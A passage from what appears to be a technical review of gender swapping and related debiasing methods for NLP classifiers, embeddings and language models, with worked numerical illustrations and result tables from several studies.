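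The smallest gaps also amount to only a few sentences. If exactly half of the pairs are abusive, there are 288 abusive sentences about each gender, and an FNED of 0.006 is a difference of about two sentences. The drop from 0.044 to 0.006 is about eleven sentences. Park and colleagues report only the average of their ten runs, not the spread, so it is hard to tell how stable differences this small are.

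### Equal errors and fewer errors

The gaps in the GRU nearly closed, but its AUC on the templates rose only from 0.633 to 0.657, so it still ranked about one pair in three wrongly. Debiased embeddings alone produced the same small gain but left the gaps open. Part of the gain may not reflect better recognition of abuse, because scoring all sentences about women too high lowers AUC somewhat by itself.

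Park and colleagues do not report the false positive rates, but they can be roughly estimated. The estimate assumes that the scores of abusive and harmless sentences follow bell curves of the same width, that the threshold makes the false positive and false negative rates equal on the templates, and that the remaining bias is still against women. The AUC then implies an average false positive rate, and the FPED is the difference between the rates for the two genders.

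| GRU (illustration) | Harmless sentences about women flagged | Harmless sentences about men flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 53% | 28% |
| Swapping | 41% | 37% |
| Swapping and debiased embeddings | 39% | 37% |
| Swapping and fine-tuning | 35% | 25% |
| All three | 26% | 20% |

On these assumptions, the swap produces 12 fewer false alarms per 100 harmless sentences about women and nine more per 100 about men. It mostly redistributes the errors, much as it did with the coreference system's guesses. Park and colleagues don't say whether "You are a good woman" now passed as harmless, and with error rates like these, that would be nearly a matter of luck.

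Adding fine-tuning to gender swapping more than doubled both equality differences, undoing much of the swap's improvement. But in the illustration, the false alarm rates for women and men are 35% and 25%, both lower than the 41% and 37% with swapping alone. Someone who wants fewer harmless posts taken down should therefore prefer the fine-tuned network, even though its rates are less equal. A developer who looked only at FPED would choose the wrong one. The attention GRU avoided this trade-off. With all three remedies, it reached an AUC of 0.912 on the templates and had its smallest gaps.

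It's less clear why fine-tuning widened the GRU's gaps. The slower second round of training may have given the swapped tweets less influence over a network that had already settled. Fine-tuning after swapping barely changed the CNN's gaps, and in the attention GRU it widened one and narrowed the other, so there may be no general rule.

Every remedy lowered AUC on the original test set, by 0.004 to 0.035. Park and colleagues assume that changing the data or the model sometimes keeps the network from using important features unrelated to bias. But some of the loss probably comes from the model relying less on female words, which do help predict the label in tweets from this source.

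The loss from swapping may be so small because another shortcut survives. In *Call me sexist, but*, Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020) tested a crude classifier that labels a tweet sexist if it contains any gendered word. It reached an F1 score of 73 out of 100 on Waseem and Hovy's tweets combined with a later set of patronising ones. Swapping does not weaken this rule, because it treats male and female words alike. This is the side effect from the illustration with 1,000 tweets, and it seems likely to occur with the real collection too.

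### Did the test suit the classifier?

One explanation for the low AUC of 0.63 on such simple sentences is that the networks had learned to detect sexism, while the templates test for abuse in general. Few people would call "You are a stupid man" sexist, although it is rude, so a good sexism classifier might well not flag it, which would lower its score.

An extreme case shows how much this could matter. Suppose that only abuse of women counts as sexist, and that a perfect classifier gives every abusive sentence about women a score of 1 and everything else a score of 0. When it compares an abusive sentence with a harmless one, it is right whenever the abusive sentence is about a woman. When the sentence is about a man, the scores are tied, which counts as half. Its AUC on the templates is

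½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75.

If only half of the abusive sentences about women are sexist, and "You are a stupid woman" is merely rude, the AUC falls to ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ½ = 0.625, about what the real networks scored. In this illustration, the mismatch alone could account for the whole shortfall.

The same reasoning applies differently to the two equality differences. In the version with an AUC of 0.75, the perfect sexism classifier misses all the "abuse" of men and none of the abuse of women, so its FNED is 1, the worst possible value. Its FPED is 0, because it never flags a harmless sentence. A large FNED is therefore weak evidence against a sexism classifier, but a large FPED is strong evidence, because no definition of sexism makes "You are a friendly woman" worse than "You are a friendly man". This makes the fall in FPED from 0.254 to 0.040 the more convincing half of the result.

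Several comparisons support the idea of a mismatch. The same networks, trained with word2vec on the abusive tweets, reached an AUC of 0.997 or more on the same templates, so they were capable of the task. Dixon and colleagues' toxicity classifier scored 0.952 on templates that matched its labels. A first round of training on general abuse raised the GRU's score from 0.633 to 0.761. Samory and colleagues also found the reverse mismatch, where toxicity scores from a widely used Google service were worse at detecting sexism in tweets than any other method they tested.

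The abusive tweets differ from the sexist ones in number and selection as well as in label. There are over three times as many abusive tweets, and Founta and colleagues chose some of them because they contained offensive words, which are also what separates the abusive templates from the harmless ones. Waseem and Hovy's search deliberately included harmless tweets with clearly offensive words, so such words are weaker evidence of sexism in that dataset. The templates also lack words like "#mkr" and "Kat", from which a network might have learned to recognise sexism.

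The labels are also an imprecise measure of sexism. Samory and colleagues had five people re-label 678 of the tweets that Waseem and Hovy had marked as sexist, using definitions based on psychological questionnaires. A majority found only 278 of them sexist. About half of the tweets they judged uncivil were merely rude, such as one that wished a contestant would be hit by a bus. The networks were therefore trained on some tweets that were labeled "sexist" but were only generally rude. This makes the mismatch between the two tasks smaller than their names suggest, and it means noisy labels are another cause of the low AUC.

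The mismatch probably explains a large part of the low score, but this experiment can't separate it from the other causes. Separating them would require templates in which the offensive half is actually sexist. Researchers have since built a template test set for misogyny, which *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) uses, but its identity terms are all synonyms for "woman", so it can't be used to compare errors about women with errors about men.

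### What Park and colleagues left untested

Park and colleagues measured bias only on artificial sentences, and the wording of such sentences affects the result. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) showed this in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*. They wrote 43 variants of five templates used by Dixon and colleagues, keeping much the same meaning, for example "can be described as a" instead of "is a". For a toxicity classifier, the average FPED across the variants was 25% lower than with the original wording, and the average FNED was 127% higher. The 85% fall in both gaps in the Park experiment is probably too large to be an accident of wording, but the smaller differences between combinations of remedies could be.

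Five years later, in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023) tested swapping on real online comments. They trained three small language models (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) to detect toxicity, with and without copies of the comments in which they had swapped the identity terms. With the copies, the gap between the shares of toxic comments about men and about women that RoBERTa caught fell from 3.2 to 0.9 percentage points, and the gap in false positives fell from 0.5 to 0.1. RoBERTa's AUC rose from 0.851 to 0.873, so swapping did not reduce its accuracy.

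The improvement is similar in proportion to the one on templates, but the gaps were small to begin with. The test was also favorable, since Elsafoury and colleagues had balanced the test comments with the same kind of swap they used for training. On the original comments, the three models started with gaps of 8 to 11 points in the share of toxic comments caught.

The 2018 test does not include non-binary people. *T* has only two members, male and female, and every identity term belongs to one of them, so a network could flag every sentence about non-binary people and still have an FPED of zero.

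Park and colleagues end by claiming that their methods "can easily be extended" to race and to other tasks, but they tested neither. The racist tweets they set aside would not have helped much, because nine users wrote all 1,972 of the racist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's part of the collection. When Elsafoury and colleagues swapped terms for racial groups in the same way as terms for men and women, the results were less consistent than for gender.

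## Using the swap together with other methods

A gender swap gives male and female words the same link to the label, but it can't lower the proportion of examples containing those words that are labeled abusive. It also doesn't remove any bias in the initial word embeddings, so training has to overcome it. Other methods address these problems, and they work best with the swap when they change something it doesn't.

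Multiplying the shares of a bias that each method leaves on its own gives a rough standard for judging a combination. In a hypothetical case where one method leaves 40% of a bias and another leaves 70%, the two together should leave 40% × 70% = 28% if they work independently. If they leave clearly more than 28%, the methods overlap. If they leave more than 40%, they conflict, because the better method would have removed more of the bias by itself.

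### Adding harmless texts

Dixon and colleagues wanted to correct the high toxicity scores for sentences like "I am a gay man" without paying people to label more comments. They listed 51 identity terms and compared how often each occurs in toxic comments and in all comments. For the terms with the largest mismatch, they added harmless texts containing the term until the toxic share of texts with that term matched the toxic share of the whole collection.

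We can estimate how many texts this takes from the published frequencies. "Gay" occurred in 3% of toxic comments but 0.5% of all comments. Raising its overall frequency to 3% to remove the mismatch means adding about 3,200 texts, or 2.5% of 127,820. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 texts in total, so "gay" probably accounted for most of them.

The new texts came from Wikipedia articles, which Dixon and colleagues assumed to be harmless. They labelled 1,000 of the texts to check this, and 99.5% were harmless. They also balanced short and long texts separately, since toxic comments tend to be short and their network was sensitive to length. Otherwise the network might have learned that "gay" is harmless in long texts and toxic in short ones.

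For comparison, they trained a control version with 4,620 randomly chosen passages from Wikipedia articles. They trained each version ten times.

| Measure | Original comments | Random passages added | Passages with identity terms added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, ordinary test set | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC, templates | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| FPED | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| FNED | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

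The random passages made every measure slightly worse, so the improvement came from the identity terms, not from the extra text. Many later studies lack such a control. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) criticises recent work for ignoring the effect of further training when measuring the effect of debiasing.

The FPED values are too large for a single network, because each of the 51 terms can add at most 1. They are probably totals over the ten runs. If so, the false positive rate for a typical term differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points at first and about 10 afterwards, so most of the inequality remained. FNED also fell, which is reassuring because adding only harmless texts could have taught the network to miss abuse of the same groups.

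In the invented collection of 1,000 tweets, the swap left 50% of the tweets about each gender sexist, and each gender then needed 1,000 more harmless tweets to reach 10%. The developer would have to find just as many without the swap. Adding 1,000 harmless tweets about women would lower the sexist share of those tweets from 120 out of 200 to 120 out of 1,200, which is 10%, and the tweets about men are already at 10%. The swap makes a difference when the developer finds fewer than 1,000.

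| New harmless tweets about women (illustration) | Without swap: women | Without swap: men | With swap: both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| 250 | 27% | 10% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The swap also helps when the new texts come from a different source. If the 1,000 texts about women were encyclopedia sentences, a network could learn that "woman" is harmless in that style, while 60% of the tweets about women would still be sexist, compared with 10% of those about men. Within the tweets, the swap makes the two rates equal, but at 50%, so the added texts should resemble those the classifier will judge.

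### Writing new text for a chatbot

People can also write new texts, since swapping only reuses existing ones. In *Queens are Powerful too*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2019) worked with LIGHT, a collection of fantasy-game dialogues in which 73% of the gendered words are male. A swap turns its kings into queens, but it also turns a wife who spends her days cleaning into a husband who does the same.

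Dinan and colleagues therefore paid workers to rewrite characters by hand and to invent new ones, and gave them an adventurous woman as an example. Even so, the workers invented three times as many male characters as female ones, and Dinan and colleagues discarded the new male characters. The resulting characters led to 507 new dialogues, about 6% of the original collection.

They combined this with an automatic swap and a third method, which marks each training example by whether the reply contains male words, female words, both or neither. Developers can then set the marker to get the kind of reply they want. The model trained with all three methods came closest to the gender balance of human replies. A safety classifier rated 10.4% of its replies offensive, compared with 14.3% for the model trained without these methods.

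The comparison gives the combination some advantage. During the test, the models trained with markers received the marker for the human reply, which indicated whether to use gendered words. A model trained only on swapped dialogues had no such marker. Human judges found the speaker's gender harder to guess from the combined model's replies, and found the replies just as engaging, but Dinan and colleagues had set the marker to "neither" for that test.

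### Measuring occupation bias

Lu and colleagues ran the most detailed early test of gender swapping combined with debiased embeddings. The networks they used are obsolete, but the experiment shows how two methods that each reduce bias can create a new bias when used together.

They compared two versions of the swap. The naive version exchanges every gendered word on the list. The grammar-aware version uses part of speech to decide whether "her" becomes "him" or "his", as Zhao and colleagues did. It also does not swap gendered words that refer to a person named in the text, so "Queen Elizabeth" does not become "King Elizabeth".

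To measure bias, they compared a model's scores for pairs of sentences such as "The doctor ran because he was late" and "The doctor ran because she was late". In coreference resolution, the score *s* indicates how strongly the system links the pronoun to the occupation. The bias for an occupation *o* is the average difference over 20 such templates:

*B*(*o*) = average of [*s*(sentence with "he") − *s*(sentence with "she")].

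A positive value means that the system links the occupation more readily to "he". Lu and colleagues then averaged the size of this bias over some 60 occupations, ignoring the sign:

aggregate bias = average of |*B*(*o*)|.

Without the absolute value, a bias towards "she" for nurses would cancel out a bias towards "he" for engineers. But the aggregate doesn't show the direction of the bias, so Lu and colleagues also reported a signed average for one of their systems.

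The same formula works for a language model, which predicts the next word of a text. In this case, *s* is the logarithm of the probability of the occupation after a beginning such as "He is a". In one example, "doctor" scored −9.72 after "He is a" and −9.77 after "She is a". The difference of 0.05 means the model gave "doctor" a probability about 5% higher after "He is a".

### When debiased embeddings help and when they backfire

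Of the two coreference systems, the first keeps its pre-trained word embeddings fixed, while the second adjusts them during training. Lu and colleagues could therefore debias the second system's embeddings before training, after training or both. They used the grammar-aware swap throughout.

| Remedy | First system: F1 | First system: bias | Second system: F1 | Second system: bias | Second system: bias with sign |
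|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 3.00 | 69.1 | 2.95 | +2.74 |
| Embeddings debiased before training | 67.1 | 2.03 | 68.8 | 2.50 | +2.24 |
| Embeddings debiased after training | – | – | 66.0 | 0.90 | +0.14 |
| Embeddings debiased before and after | – | – | 66.5 | 1.38 | −0.54 |
| Swap | 67.4 | 1.03 | 69.0 | 0.93 | +0.07 |
| Swap, debiased before | 67.1 | 0.51 | 68.5 | 0.72 | +0.39 |
| Swap, debiased after | – | – | 66.1 | 2.03 | −2.03 |
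| Swap, debiased before and after | – | – | 65.9 | 2.89 | −2.89 |

In the first system, the swap cut the bias by 66%, debiased embeddings cut it by 32%, and the two together cut it by 83%. That is more than the 77% expected if the methods acted independently, so neither weakens the other's effect, as in the coreference experiment by Zhao and colleagues. This makes sense, because training on swapped texts can't change embeddings that stay fixed. F1 on the ordinary test hardly changed.

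In the second system, debiasing the vectors before training reduced bias by only 15%, probably because training put much of the bias back. Lu and colleagues infer this from the further change they saw when they debiased the vectors again after training. The swap alone reduced bias by 68%, and adding debiasing before training raised this to 75%.

Debiasing the vectors after training gave very different results. Without the swap, it reduced the bias by 69% but lowered F1 by three points. With the swap, it reduced the bias by only 31%, and the remaining bias favoured "she". The signed and absolute values are the same size, which is only possible if practically every occupation leaned towards "she", including engineer and banker. When Lu and colleagues debiased the vectors both before and after training, the bias was nearly as large as at the start, but reversed. The aggregate reduction of 2%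 doesn't reflect this reversal.

Lu and colleagues call this overcorrection but do not work out its cause. A plausible explanation is that the network's later layers had learned to compensate for bias in the vectors. As an illustration, suppose the vectors raise the score for "he" by three points and the later layers add nothing. Debiasing the vectors then removes the bias. Training on swapped texts can also bring the total to zero, for example with two points towards "he" in the vectors and two towards "she" in the later layers. Debiasing the vectors after such training leaves the two points towards "she".

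A developer who uses both methods should therefore debias the embeddings first and then train on the swapped texts, so that training can adjust to the change. The developer should also check the direction of any remaining bias, because absolute measures such as the aggregate, FPED and FNED can't distinguish leftover bias from bias that the remedies created.

### Why the more careful swap did less

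Lu and colleagues also trained a small language model on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They judged its predictions by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better.

| Remedy for the language model | Perplexity | Reduction in bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4 | – |
| Embeddings debiased after training | 1,128.2 | 72% |
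| Grammar-aware swap | 84.0 | 46% |
| Naive swap | 83.6 | 85% |

Debiasing after training ruined the model, so its low bias is of little use. Surprisingly, the naive swap reduced bias much more than the grammar-aware swap did.

The test favours the naive swap because Lu and colleagues create the test pairs by applying that swap to sentences such as "He is a doctor", which contain no names. They expected training with the same swap to remove the measured bias completely.

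The rule about names probably matters as well, because many gendered words in an encyclopedia refer to people the article names. Suppose "engineer" occurs with "he" in 100 sentences and with "she" in 20. The naive swap produces 120 of each. If the grammar-aware version skips three quarters of the sentences because they are about named people, it adds only 5 sentences with "he" and 25 with "she", so "he" is still more than twice as common, at 105 to 45. The rule prevents factual errors, but it also means that many of the sentences from which the model learns that engineers are men get no swapped copy.

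It is unclear how often the rule applied. Lu and colleagues don't explain how they linked pronouns to names in Wikitext-2, which lacks the labels for these links that the coreference texts have. They tested the naive swap only on the language model, so they can't say how the rule affected coreference resolution. Chance may also have contributed, since only about 7,600 of the 36,718 sentences contained a gendered word.

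### Partners for pre-trained language models

Developers now usually start from a language model that others have trained, and further training on swapped sentences can damage it. Parihar and colleagues measured the damage by how often a model prefers a meaningful word to a meaningless one. For BERT, this share fell from 79.9% to 68.4% after training with a word-list swap. It was 78.7% when a larger model first rewrote the swapped sentences in a fuller context and the researchers discarded the 30% that BERT rated most uncertain in meaning. BERT's preference for stereotyped sentences, where 50% is neutral, fell from 60.0% to 58.6% with the swap alone and to 57.8% with rewriting and filtering. These steps thus mainly limited the swap's damage to the model. Rewriting also requires a larger model, which may introduce its own stereotypes.

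Görge and colleagues filter out strongly stereotyped sentences before swapping. This order makes sense because the swap would otherwise turn a claim that women can't drive into a claim that men can't. Yet when they fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the treated texts, the models did not consistently do better on bias tests.

Swapping can also be combined with methods that alter the trained model's internal representations, the lists of numbers into which it converts a sentence. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a simple classifier to predict gender from these numbers, removes the information the classifier used, and repeats. SentenceDebias compares the representations of original and swapped sentences to estimate a gender direction, then subtracts it. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) suggests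 that these methods are more aggressive than swapping because they try to remove all information about gender.

Drechsel and Herbold (2025), in *GRADIEND*, tested INLP and SentenceDebias in combination with swapping. They ranked the methods on two bias tests and converted the ranks to a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Swapping alone scored 0.44, INLP alone 0.67 and the two together 0.75. SentenceDebias scored 0.60 alone and 0.57 with swapping. Adding swapping raised its score from 0.48 to 0.71 on a test of stereotyped word choices but lowered it from 0.72 to 0.43 on a test of associations in the representations, so whether the two methods conflict depends on the test. The scores are based only on ranks, and the results with swapping come from five older models, while those for INLP and SentenceDebias alone include two newer ones.

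*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested four bias-correction methods on ten already trained language models and found that reducing one bias, such as gender, often made another worse, such as race or religion. None of the four was a gender swap, but a developer who adds such a correction to a model trained on gender-swapped data should test for other biases as well as gender.

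| Partner method | What it changes | What it needs | What it adds to a gender swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding harmless texts | How often identity terms occur in abusive texts | A source of harmless texts, ideally similar to those the model will judge | Lowers the rate of abuse that both genders share |
| Writing new texts | The roles and situations in the collection | Paid writers and careful instructions | Content that swapping can't produce |
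| Debiasing embeddings before training | The starting word vectors | Access to the vectors and a list of gendered words | Removes bias that training can't reach, above all in fixed vectors |
| Debiasing embeddings after training | The vectors of a finished network | The same, but no retraining | Can reverse the bias and damage the model |
| First training on a larger, less biased collection | What the network knows before the main task | A second labelled collection | Often fewer errors overall, sometimes with larger gaps between genders |
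| Markers for gendered words | The wording of generated replies | A count of gendered words in each training reply | Control over wording after training |
| Rewriting and filtering | The quality of the swapped sentences | A larger language model | Limits the damage to the model's general ability |
| INLP | The representations in a finished model | Access to the representations and sentences sorted by gender | Removes further information about gender |

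## Names, grammar and other words that a list of pairs misses

A swap list pairs each gendered word with one partner, on the assumption that the two can be exchanged without changing the rest of the sentence. This works for "he" and "she" in English, but it works badly for first names and for words with several meanings. In a language such as Spanish, it produces ungrammatical sentences.

### Words without a suitable partner

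Lu and colleagues' list pairs "manager" with "manageress". Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, object that "manager" has become neutral over time and that the pair preserves its male reading. Suppose that "manager" refers to a man in 80 sentences and to a woman in 20. With the pair on the list, the swapped copies replace "manager" with "manageress", so "manager" still occurs 80 times with men and 20 times with women. Deleting the pair would work better, because "manager" would then stay in the copies while the pronouns change, and it would occur 100 times with men and 100 times with women.

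Other words have no partner. Hall Maudslay and colleagues mention "uterus" and "breastfeed". A program has to leave these words unchanged, so the swapped copy can describe a man with a uterus. A list can also miss a variant spelling, for example by including "mum" but not "mom".

Some words are gendered in only one of their senses. In *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, Tokpo and Calders (2023) applied Hall Maudslay and colleagues' word list to online biographies. One woman's bachelor's and master's degrees became "his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". In another biography, Laura became Anthony, but the list lacked "herself", so he learned programming by "teaching herself some Python". A longer list would fix the second error, but every added word with a second meaning would bring more errors like the first.

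### First names

Zhao and colleagues replaced names with codes, and Lu and colleagues did not swap a gendered word if it referred to a named person. Both methods have drawbacks. Tokpo and Calders point out that people use models on text with real names, so a model trained on codes can still associate those names with a gender.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues argue that skipping named people can even strengthen a bias. In their example, a text about Tom later calls him "a successful and powerful executive". Because "he" refers to Tom, the program doesn't change it, so the copy adds a second text about a male executive.

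This can make the bias worse or better, depending on whether one measures the difference between the counts or their ratio. In the earlier illustration, "engineer" occurred with "he" in 100 sentences and with "she" in 20, and three quarters of the sentences were about named people. If the program copies those sentences unchanged instead of leaving them out, the totals become 180 and 60. The difference grows from 80 sentences to 120, but the ratio falls from 5:1 to 3:1. The ratio would get worse only if the sentences about unnamed people had used "she" more often than "he".

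Hall Maudslay and colleagues swap names too, a method they call the Names Intervention. They took first names from US Social Security Administration records, which list how many boys and girls received each name, and paired the 2,500 most common male names with the 2,500 most common female ones.

Paired names have to be similar both in frequency and in how strongly they are associated with a gender. If the program matched names only by frequency, it might pair "John" with "Taylor", a name that both men and women have. The swap would then turn a male Taylor into John, changing his pronouns but not his gender. If the program matched names only by strength of gender association, it might pair "James" with a rare name such as "Sybil". Sybil would then appear almost entirely in contexts that used to be about James, and would in effect become a male name.

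They therefore treated each name as a point with two coordinates: how many people of its main gender have the name, and how many people of the other gender do. The distance between two points measures how badly the names match. A standard procedure, the Hungarian method, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance. Names such as "Rose" and "Mark" are also ordinary words, so the program first uses software that recognises names in context.

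To test this, they trained word embeddings on English newspaper text (the Gigaword collection) and on Wikipedia. They measured whether words for mathematics or science were closer to male words, and words for the arts closer to female ones. The table gives the effect size, where 0 means no difference and a positive value means a difference in the stereotyped direction.

| Remedy | Newspapers: maths and arts | Newspapers: science and arts | Wikipedia: maths and arts | Wikipedia: science and arts |
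|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.64 | 1.51 |
| Swap without names | 0.67 | 1.05 | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| Swap that skips named people | 1.16 | 1.46 | 1.52 | 1.57 |
| Swap with names | −0.49 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 1.54 |
| Debiased embeddings | −0.73 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 1.24 |

In the newspapers, swapping that skipped named people left most of the bias in place but did not increase it, which fits the counts above. Swapping names as well removed far more. Bias was harder to remove from Wikipedia, where none of these swaps made a real difference for science and the arts. Debiased embeddings scored closer to 0 than the swap with names on three of the four measures. For maths and arts in the newspapers, both methods went past 0, and debiasing went further.

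### Historical people and false facts

Swapping names also produces false statements about real people. Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Counter-GAP*, a coreference test built from real passages and their swapped copies. They regard a copy as invalid if it contradicts common knowledge, for instance by changing a historical figure's gender. They therefore took their passages mainly from fiction, asked annotators to reject contradictions, and removed passages about real people. They also dropped a passage if annotators did not link the pronoun to the same position in every version. Of 2,585 passages, 1,002 remained, though some were removed to balance the number of male and female originals.

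Xie and colleagues needed no list of names, because each passage had two men and two women whose names could be swapped. In one passage, Tom and Herbert swap names with Maria and Julia. Xie and colleagues also found that training on texts with swapped names reduced bias more than training on texts with anonymised names, which is evidence against replacing names with codes, as Zhao and colleagues did.

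How much a false fact matters depends on the model's purpose. An error about whether Elizabeth was a queen matters little for a classifier of abusive tweets but is a problem for a language model that answers questions.

### How often an English swap goes wrong

In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022) checked a random sample of 500 sentences that a word-list swap had produced from English web pages, and found errors in 22 of them (4.4%). Most had a pronoun that no longer matched a name, as in a sports report that refers to the male baseball player Onelki Garcia as "she". Their program did not swap names, so the Names Intervention should prevent many of these errors.

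This seems to be the only published audit of its kind, and it covered just 500 sentences, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 7%. Gupta and colleagues' program also worked on long passages, so the sample may include sentences without gendered words, which the swap could not have damaged. If so, the error rate among the sentences it changed is higher.

An error rate of 4.4% per sentence is tolerable for tweets but adds up in longer texts. For example, if errors were independent, a 40-sentence text would have an 83% chance of containing at least one. Errors probably cluster, because a text that mentions Garcia once is likely to mention him again, so the real figure should be lower.

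### Replacing texts instead of copying them

Hall Maudslay and colleagues also introduced CDS, which swaps each text with a probability of one half instead of adding a swapped copy. They were concerned that copying makes the statistics of a collection unnatural. Almost every word then occurs an even number of times, no word occurs just once, and the vocabulary is too small for the amount of text. CDS either swaps a whole document or leaves it unchanged, so that nobody changes gender halfway through.

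CDS was better than copying in 80% of their comparisons of direct bias, excluding one test where the two were indistinguishable, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. Tokpo and Calders note that nobody had shown that the unnatural statistics do harm. The practical advantage is clearer, since training on half as much text takes about half as long.

The disadvantage is that CDS balances the genders only on average. Suppose a word occurs in four documents, all about men. Copying produces exactly four male and four female versions. With CDS, all four documents have a one in eight chance of ending up with the same gender. For ten documents, the chance is one in 512. CDS therefore suits embeddings trained on millions of documents better than a classifier trained on a few thousand tweets. The classifier would also lose the benefit of training on both versions of each tweet.

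### Bias between words that are not gendered

Names were swapped mainly to address indirect bias, meaning gender associations that remain between words that are not themselves gendered. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) had demonstrated this problem in debiased embeddings in *Lipstick on a Pig*. Debiasing makes "nurse" equally close to "he" and "she", but "nurse" is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", all of which people associate with women.

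A short calculation shows why it survives. Let *g* be a vector of length 1 that points in the estimated gender direction, and let *w* and *v* be the vectors of two words. Debiasing replaces *w* with *w*′ = *w* − (*w*·*g*)*g*, and *v* likewise. The similarity of the two new vectors is

*w*′·*v*′ = *w*·*v* − (*w*·*g*)(*v*·*g*).

The similarity so falls only by the product of the two gender components, which is usually small. As an illustration, if "nurse" and "receptionist" have a similarity of 0.60 and each has a gender component of 0.2, the similarity falls by 0.04 to 0.56. Rescaling both vectors to their old length raises it to 0.58. The words that used to lean towards women therefore remain neighbours.

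Gonen and Goldberg tested this on two kinds of debiased embeddings. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words, leaving out words like "mother" that are gendered by definition, and had a program sort them into two clusters without telling it which words were male or female. Before debiasing, the clusters matched gender almost perfectly. Afterwards, they still matched for 92.5% of the words in one set of embeddings and 85.6% in the other. Random sorting would give about 50%.

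They also trained a classifier on 1,000 formerly biased words to predict the former gender bias of 4,000 others. It was right for 88.9% of them in one set of embeddings and 96.5% in the other. A program that screens job applications could learn to favor men in the same way, from words that merely tend to appear in men's CVs.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues repeated both tests with gender swapping. They scored the clusters from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the clusters match gender exactly. Swapping names with CDS lowered the score by 58% for the newspapers, to 0.420, and by 39% for Wikipedia, to 0.609. No method without swapped names lowered it nearly as much. Giving the same names to the debiasing method for embeddings lowered the score by only 11% for the newspapers and 1% for Wikipedia, so the longer list can't fully explain the improvement. Swapping changes the contexts that determine every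 word's vector, including those of "nurse" and "receptionist", while debiasing only removes one direction from the vectors afterwards.

The classifier nevertheless recovered the former gender of 88.9% of the words in the Wikipedia embeddings. The two results are compatible because clustering detects only the most prominent divisions among the words, while a classifier trained on 1,000 labelled examples can find a much fainter pattern. Swapping names made gender less prominent but left most of the information about it in place.

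Removing all of the association between words that share a gender bias may not be desirable. Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that "engineer" and "car" could each be associated with men and still belong together for reasons that have little to do with gender. They also tested whether the embeddings retained legitimate information about gender, using analogies such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece". The original newspaper embeddings got 9.3% of the answers wrong and the best debiased version got 27.1% wrong, but all the swapped versions did better than the original. This is an argument for swapping even where debiasing scores slightly better on direct bias.

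### Languages where the whole sentence changes

In Spanish, articles and adjectives must agree with the gender of the noun. "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" (the German engineer is very skilled) becomes "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta" for a woman, so four of the six words change. A list that only turns "ingeniero" into "ingeniera" produces the ungrammatical "El ingeniera alemán es muy experto". Hebrew also marks gender on verbs.

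*Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that swaps gender in four steps. It analyses the grammar of a sentence, changes the gender of one noun that refers to a person, identifies which other words have to change, and puts those words into their new forms.

The third step is the difficult one. Each word has a tag that records its gender, number and other grammatical features. The program looks for the most probable sequence of tags *m*, given the tree of grammatical links *T* and the parts of speech *p*:

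Pr(*m* | *T*, *p*) ∝ Π φ*ᵢ*(*mᵢ*) · ψ(*mᵢ*, *mⱼ* | *pᵢ*, *pⱼ*, *ℓ*).

The product has one term for each link in the tree. The factor ψ scores how well the tags of two linked words fit together, given their parts of speech and the type of link *ℓ*. The program learns these scores from sentences that linguists have analysed. The factor φ discourages unnecessary changes. It equals α if a word keeps its old tag and 1 if it doesn't. Zmigrod and colleagues set α to about 2.7.

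Suppose that ψ is 20 when an adjective and its noun agree in gender and 1 when they don't. Once the noun is "ingeniera", leaving "experto" masculine scores 2.7 × 1 = 2.7 and making it feminine scores 1 × 20 = 20, so the program changes it. In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and a writer), the two joined nouns need not have the same gender. ψ is therefore about equal either way, and the program leaves "escritor" masculine because φ is higher for that choice. Zmigrod and colleagues report this mistake, which their program makes because it can't tell that both nouns refer to the same person.

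They tested the program on 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences that native speakers had converted by hand. The program produced the right form for 90% of the Spanish words and 87% of the Hebrew words, not counting the noun that started each change. These figures overstate how well it works because they include words that were already correct. Of the tags that needed to change, the program found 74% in Spanish and 62% in Hebrew, while simple agreement rules found 51% and 40%.

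Zmigrod and colleagues then trained small language models on a million Wikipedia sentences in each of four languages, with and without the converted copies. They compared the probabilities of the male and female forms of phrases such as "the good engineer". Their method reduced the gap between the two forms by an average factor of 2.5, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish.

The table gives the logarithms of the probabilities for one Spanish example. A value closer to zero means a more probable phrase.

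| Phrase | Original texts | With word-list swap | With converted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| El ingeniero bueno (male, correct) | −27.6 | −27.8 | −28.5 |
| La ingeniera buena (female, correct) | −31.3 | −31.6 | −30.5 |
| El ingeniera bueno (ungrammatical) | −32.2 | −27.1 | −33.5 |

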